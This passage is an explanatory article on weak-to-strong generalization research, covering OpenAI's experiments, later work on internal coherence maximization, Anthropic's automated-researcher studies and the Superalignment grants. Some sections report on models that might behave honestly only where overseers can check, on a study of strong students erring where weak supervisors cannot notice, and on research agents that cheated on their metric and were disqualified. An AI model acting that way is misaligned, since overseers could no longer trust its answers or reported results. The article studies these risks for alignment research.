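A student trained for long enough on unlimited data with weak labels should end up giving exactly its supervisor's answers, for a PGR of zero. The experiments showed the beginnings of this. When the gap between the models was wide, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell, well before it had gone through the training data once. The student learned the general task first and the supervisor's particular mistakes later. This is a form of overfitting, in which a model fits its training labels so closely that it does worse on the real task.

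The team estimated the damage by stopping training when the student was most accurate. This added about 5 percentage points of PGR in reward modelling. On the language tasks, it added 15 points compared with the end of training and 10 compared with stopping when the student best matched the weak labels. The team did not count this as a valid method because finding the best moment requires the correct answers, which human overseers of a superhuman model would not have. Stopping at that moment and using generative finetuning together brought PGR in reward modelling to about 30–40%. A later theoretical paper, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), also warns against training the strong model for too long.

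The researchers also counted how often student and supervisor gave the same answer. If, for example, a supervisor is right on 60 of 100 questions and the student agrees with it on 75, at least 15 of their shared answers must be wrong. With plain finetuning, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy on all three kinds of task, so the students were copying some mistakes. The confidence loss reduced agreement, mainly on questions the supervisor had got wrong.

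Training on flawed labels still improved how the student represented the correct answers internally. The team tested this with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity. On a subset of the language tasks, a probe trained with correct labels averaged 72% accuracy on the base model before any finetuning. After the team finetuned the model on weak labels, the same kind of probe averaged 78%. Finetuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. This supports the idea that weak labels can bring out knowledge in the student that the supervisor does not have.

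The most surprising result was that larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones. The researchers had expected the opposite, because a larger model has more capacity to fit any set of labels. Izmailov said they did not fully understand the result. The paper suggests that a pretrained model may find it hard to fit a smaller model's errors, at least with limited finetuning data. In *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024), Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur developed a theory in which the student's gain depends on how badly it fits the weak labels.

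If that is right, the kind of mistakes a supervisor makes should matter as well as the number. The team tested this by making artificial sets of labels with the same error rate but different kinds of errors. When the errors were random, the student could not predict them and often kept improving throughout training. When the errors fell on the longest questions, the student quickly learned the pattern and copied it.

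Human overseers might be reliable only on easy problems. To study this case, the team finetuned models only on easy chess puzzles, using correct answers. The models did well on the test puzzles overall, but on the hardest ones they were no better than models without finetuning, and sometimes slightly worse.

In the most extreme test of copying, the team gave every language question an extra sentence stating the weak supervisor's answer, so the student could match its training label just by repeating the prompt. Average PGR fell to 0.002 with plain finetuning and 0.046 with the confidence loss, compared with around 0.2 and 0.8 on the original questions. The confidence loss still helped on several tasks, but on most of them the student did little better than its supervisor.

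## What the results show about supervising stronger AI, and the grants for further work

The Superalignment team's main claim in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* was that researchers could already study superalignment with experiments, before anyone had built a superhuman model. The team called its methods proofs of concept, did not recommend deploying them, and did not claim to have solved superalignment.

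If supervision only has to draw out knowledge already in a capable model, a human could supervise the model on questions too hard for the human to answer. If this worked well enough, people could train a superhuman reward model, or a classifier that recognises dangerous behaviour, and use it to align other superhuman systems. The experiments are cheap and quick to repeat because they need only two models of different ability and a task with known answers. In his talk on *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns said that using only GPT-2 as supervisor to align GPT-4 as well as OpenAI already had would be "a huge milestone".

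EleutherAI reproduced the basic effect with Alibaba's Qwen1.5 0.5B and Meta's Llama 3 8B, so it does not depend on OpenAI's private models. It is harder to know whether a result about small models supervising large ones applies to humans supervising superhuman models.

### Whether a superhuman model would copy human mistakes

The team acknowledged that its December results may look better than they should because OpenAI had finetuned the students on a small model's answers without first pretraining them to imitate small models. A superhuman model trained on human writing would probably be very good at predicting what people say, including their mistakes. If people then trained it on their own labels, it could learn to give the answer a human would give instead of its own best answer.

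In the team's favour, larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, and the confidence loss reduced copying further. But that trend might not hold for a student that understands its teacher better. A commenter on the Alignment Forum's post about *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* pointed out that if a teacher makes systematic mistakes, a student that is better at learning the teacher's habits will do worse. The commenter thought an even better student might recover by learning how far the teacher would want it to trust its own judgment. The team's most extreme test supports the worry about systematic mistakes, since the gains almost vanished when each question included the supervisor's answer.

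The team suggested checking the analogy by having third graders supervise its strongest models. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) describes a related test with adults. Burns and Leike, who had both moved to Anthropic, were among the researchers. Five people read pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and guessed which the man had written. They were right about 60% of the time on the test pairs, while a language model given correct labels reached 80%. When the researchers gave the model human labels for 48 other pairs, it fell well short of 80%.

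Ordinary human supervision can therefore fail to bring out an ability a model has. The result doesn't prove that the model copied human errors, because only 53.8% of those 48 labels were correct, and labels that close to chance contain little information.

Wen and colleagues' own method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), avoids human labels altogether. The model labels the examples itself, and an algorithm searches for the set of labels with the highest score:

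score = α × mutual predictability − contradictions

Mutual predictability measures how confidently the model can predict each label from all the others. It is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigns to the labels. The second term counts logical contradictions, such as marking two different answers to one maths problem as correct. Without it, the algorithm could score well by giving every example the same label. The number α sets the balance between the two terms. The algorithm starts with a few random labels, typically eight, then adds or revises one at a time. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally accepts one that lowers it, to avoid getting stuck with a poor set. The researchers then finetune the model on the resulting labels.

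ICM reached 80% on the blog posts. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, it also matched training on correct labels. This weakens the copying objection somewhat, because the model's pretraining data presumably contained many repetitions of those misconceptions, and the model could still identify them as false. However, the data probably contained corrections too. On questions that nearly everyone gets wrong, people's answers might form as coherent a set of labels as the true answers.

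### Whether the answers were already in the training data

GPT-4's training text very probably included simple science questions like those in SciQ, one of the team's language datasets. If a model has already been trained on people's answers to similar questions, a weak supervisor may only need to draw out what it learned. Future models might learn superhuman skills in other ways, such as trial and error, without human examples. The team expected those skills to be harder to draw out, which would make its experimental results too optimistic.

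"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" addressed whether weak supervision can work without earlier examples of the task through an image-recognition experiment with AlexNet as supervisor. Both students had learned from images through DINO, a method that uses no labels, so they had no category labels until AlexNet supplied them. They still outperformed AlexNet, which suggests that weak supervision can work without such examples. But people can recognise the categories in a photograph, so the test did not involve superhuman knowledge.

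The blog posts come closer, because the model was better at the task than people were. But its training data probably included many texts by writers who mentioned their gender, so it could have learned the pattern from human writing even though human readers had missed it.

Wen and colleagues also designed a task that ICM could not do. They pretended to prefer poems that contained the word "sun". ICM did no better than random guessing, because nothing in the model's concept of a good poem pointed to that preference. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for this by proving that a model can improve without labels when its expectations from pretraining are a good approximation of how the real data arise. On this account, the method works because of concepts familiar from pretraining. People would still have to teach a model any preference that it could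 not infer from what it had read. The objection still applies to knowledge that no human has written down.

### Whether a reward model would survive optimisation

The team tested its reward models only for accuracy. Training a chatbot to score highly on them would be a harder test, because if a reward model overrates some unusual kind of reply, the chatbot will tend to learn to give it, even if such replies are too rare to affect a test of accuracy. Leike acknowledged in a blog post, *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, that the team had not yet studied how well the reward models withstand this kind of optimisation.

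Wen and colleagues did carry out this step, though with labels from ICM instead of a weak supervisor. The pretrained version of Claude Sonnet 4 labelled 5,000 pairs of replies, and the researchers used the labels to train a reward model and then an assistant. They compared it with an assistant whose reward model was trained on the human labels Anthropic uses in production. The two assistants scored about the same on average, but the one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and coding.

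This is encouraging because a reward model built without human labels was good enough to train a useful assistant. But the grader was the reward model Anthropic used for Claude Opus 4, and it might have shared some of the first model's blind spots. The experiment also doesn't show whether a reward model trained on a much weaker supervisor's labels would be good enough.

### Whether a model would behave well only where people can check

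A more serious worry is that a model with aims of its own might answer honestly when people can check its answers and dishonestly when they cannot. Measuring its accuracy on questions with known answers would not reveal this. Leike called relying on the method for tasks people cannot check a "leap of faith on generalization", and said he was not a fan of taking it. He expected superhuman models to understand when people were taking that leap, which made it "a particularly natural point for models to turn on us".

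In *Scalable oversight and weak to strong generalization*, Ansh proposed two ways to test a method, depending on whether the model might be scheming. If it is not, researchers can hide the known answers and see how well the method recovers them, as OpenAI did. If it might be, one team should train models to sabotage the method, and another should show that the method still works. Ansh thought this test might be too harsh on weak-to-strong methods, because the saboteurs could alter a model's internal workings in ways that a real schemer could not. Even so, he could not see how to gain much confidence that the methods would work on a scheming model, though he did not consider the problem fatal.

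He suggested training models on hard subjects where answers can be checked, perhaps cryptography, in the hope that good behaviour would carry over to alignment research. This would avoid relying on weak labels, but a scheming model could probably tell the two subjects apart.

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Super(ficial)-alignment*, looked for a related problem in real models. They had a weak model teach a stronger one to recognise the less harmful of two replies. In some runs, they added a conflicting goal, either by directly rewarding harmful choices or by also training the student to prefer helpful replies. Their "deception score" covers the questions that a student got right without the conflict but wrong with it. It is the share of those questions that the strong model knew and the weak one did not. A model counted as knowing the answer if it gave the correct choice a probability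 above 75%.

Such mistakes appeared in almost all the experiments, and their share grew with the gap between the models. Putting an intermediate model between supervisor and student helped a little. The results confirm that a student can go wrong where its supervisor cannot notice, but "deception" is a strong word for these mistakes. The researchers created the conflict themselves, and a mistake the supervisor cannot notice does not show that the student meant to hide it. A wider gap also means more questions that only the strong model can answer, so the share of such mistakes could rise even if the new mistakes were spread at random. The work did little to test whether a model would choose to behave differently when nobody can check.

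### Using it alongside scalable oversight

To address the problem of trust, Leike proposed combining weak-to-strong training with scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people judge difficult work. Either approach could be enough if it worked perfectly, but he expected to need both. For instance, people could compare replies with the help of AI-written critiques, and researchers could then use these judgments as labels to train a strong reward model with weak-to-strong methods. If the labels were more accurate, the model would have fewer errors to overcome through generalization.

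Researchers could also check the two approaches against each other by training a model with scalable oversight and comparing its claims with those of a copy trained by weak-to-strong methods. Leike wanted many such consistency tests, including asking the same question in different ways and examining the model's internal workings. Each test would make it harder for a model to lie without contradicting itself. A sufficiently capable model could still lie and pass them all, so the tests have to be too hard for the model to pass while lying.

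Leike also roughly estimated that these methods would need to align models with up to about 10,000 times the effective pretraining compute of a human-level model. Plain weak-to-strong training might cover a factor of ten, and another factor of ten to a hundred might come from the fact that checking work is often easier than doing it. Scalable oversight and other techniques would have to supply the rest. He put superintelligence more than ten billion times beyond human level and left aligning it to the automated alignment researcher the team hoped to build. He said the figures were guesses, but they show that he did not expect weak-to-strong training to control superintelligence by itself.

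### AI agents research the problem

In 2026, Anthropic used weak-to-strong generalization to test a version of that automated researcher. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to find ways to raise PGR. Leike worked on the study, as did Kirchner, another author of the December paper. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings. In the experiments, the supervisor was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the student was a Qwen model with 4 billion. The student's main task was to predict which of two chat replies people preferred, much like the reward modelling on which OpenAI's students had done worst.

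Two of the human researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. One of their methods, with a PGR of 0.78, used the supervisor's confidence and the strong model's own predictions to estimate how likely each weak label was to be wrong. It corrected the labels, trained the student on them, then used the student's answers to correct them again.

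Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method also worked on tasks they had not been trying to solve, scoring 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding. The second-best method scored 0.75 on maths but made the student worse at coding.

These scores are hard to apply to a superhuman model. The agents could submit answers as often as they liked and see their PGR each time, so they could fit their methods to the test, but people supervising a superhuman model would have no correct answers to calculate a PGR from. Some agents also found ways to cheat, and Anthropic disqualified those results. When the researchers tried the 0.78 method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the gain was only half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. They suspected this was because they had not drawn out the base model's opinions well enough. The study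 shows that much better results on preference data are possible, at least with small models, but it does not yet show that the methods work at a larger scale.

In a follow-up, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, a weaker model designed a stronger model's training instead of labelling its data. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap between that version's safety scores and a perfect result. The released Opus 4.8 had closed 72% of the gap.

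This is closer to practical use, since the stronger model was near the frontier. However, Sonnet 5 could measure its progress with benchmarks that already detected the bad behaviour, and Anthropic noted that some failures are too rare or too new to have a benchmark. The follow-up therefore does little to address the worry about behaviour that nobody can check. Anthropic also did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

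### The Superalignment Fast Grants

On 14 December 2023, the day it released the paper, OpenAI launched a $10 million grant programme with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, to fund outside work on these problems. At least half the money reportedly came from Schmidt Futures, his philanthropic organisation, while OpenAI ran the programme. Aschenbrenner wrote in *Superalignment Fast Grants*, a post on his blog For Our Posterity, that he was excited to have made it happen.

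A few days earlier, Burns had announced $7 million in grants and more than $2 million in prizes for the best work building on the paper over the following year. OpenAI then dropped the prizes and moved that money into the grants, according to a note added to his talk. This made the programme more useful to people without other funding, because grants provide money before researchers do the work.

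OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants offered between $100,000 and $2 million to academic laboratories, nonprofits and individual researchers. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and research costs. Applicants did not need experience in alignment. OpenAI promised to respond within four weeks of the 18 February 2024 deadline.

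Weak-to-strong generalization was one of three main research directions for the grants. The others were scalable oversight and interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, which OpenAI hoped might lead to an AI lie detector. OpenAI also invited work on honesty, on resistance to deliberate attacks, and on whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reaches its answers.

There appears to be no full public list of grant recipients, so it is unclear how much OpenAI paid out or what the programme as a whole achieved. OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team three months after the deadline. By contrast, the UK's AI Security Institute announced the first 60 grantees of a later fund, the £27 million Alignment Project, to which OpenAI contributed £5.6 million.
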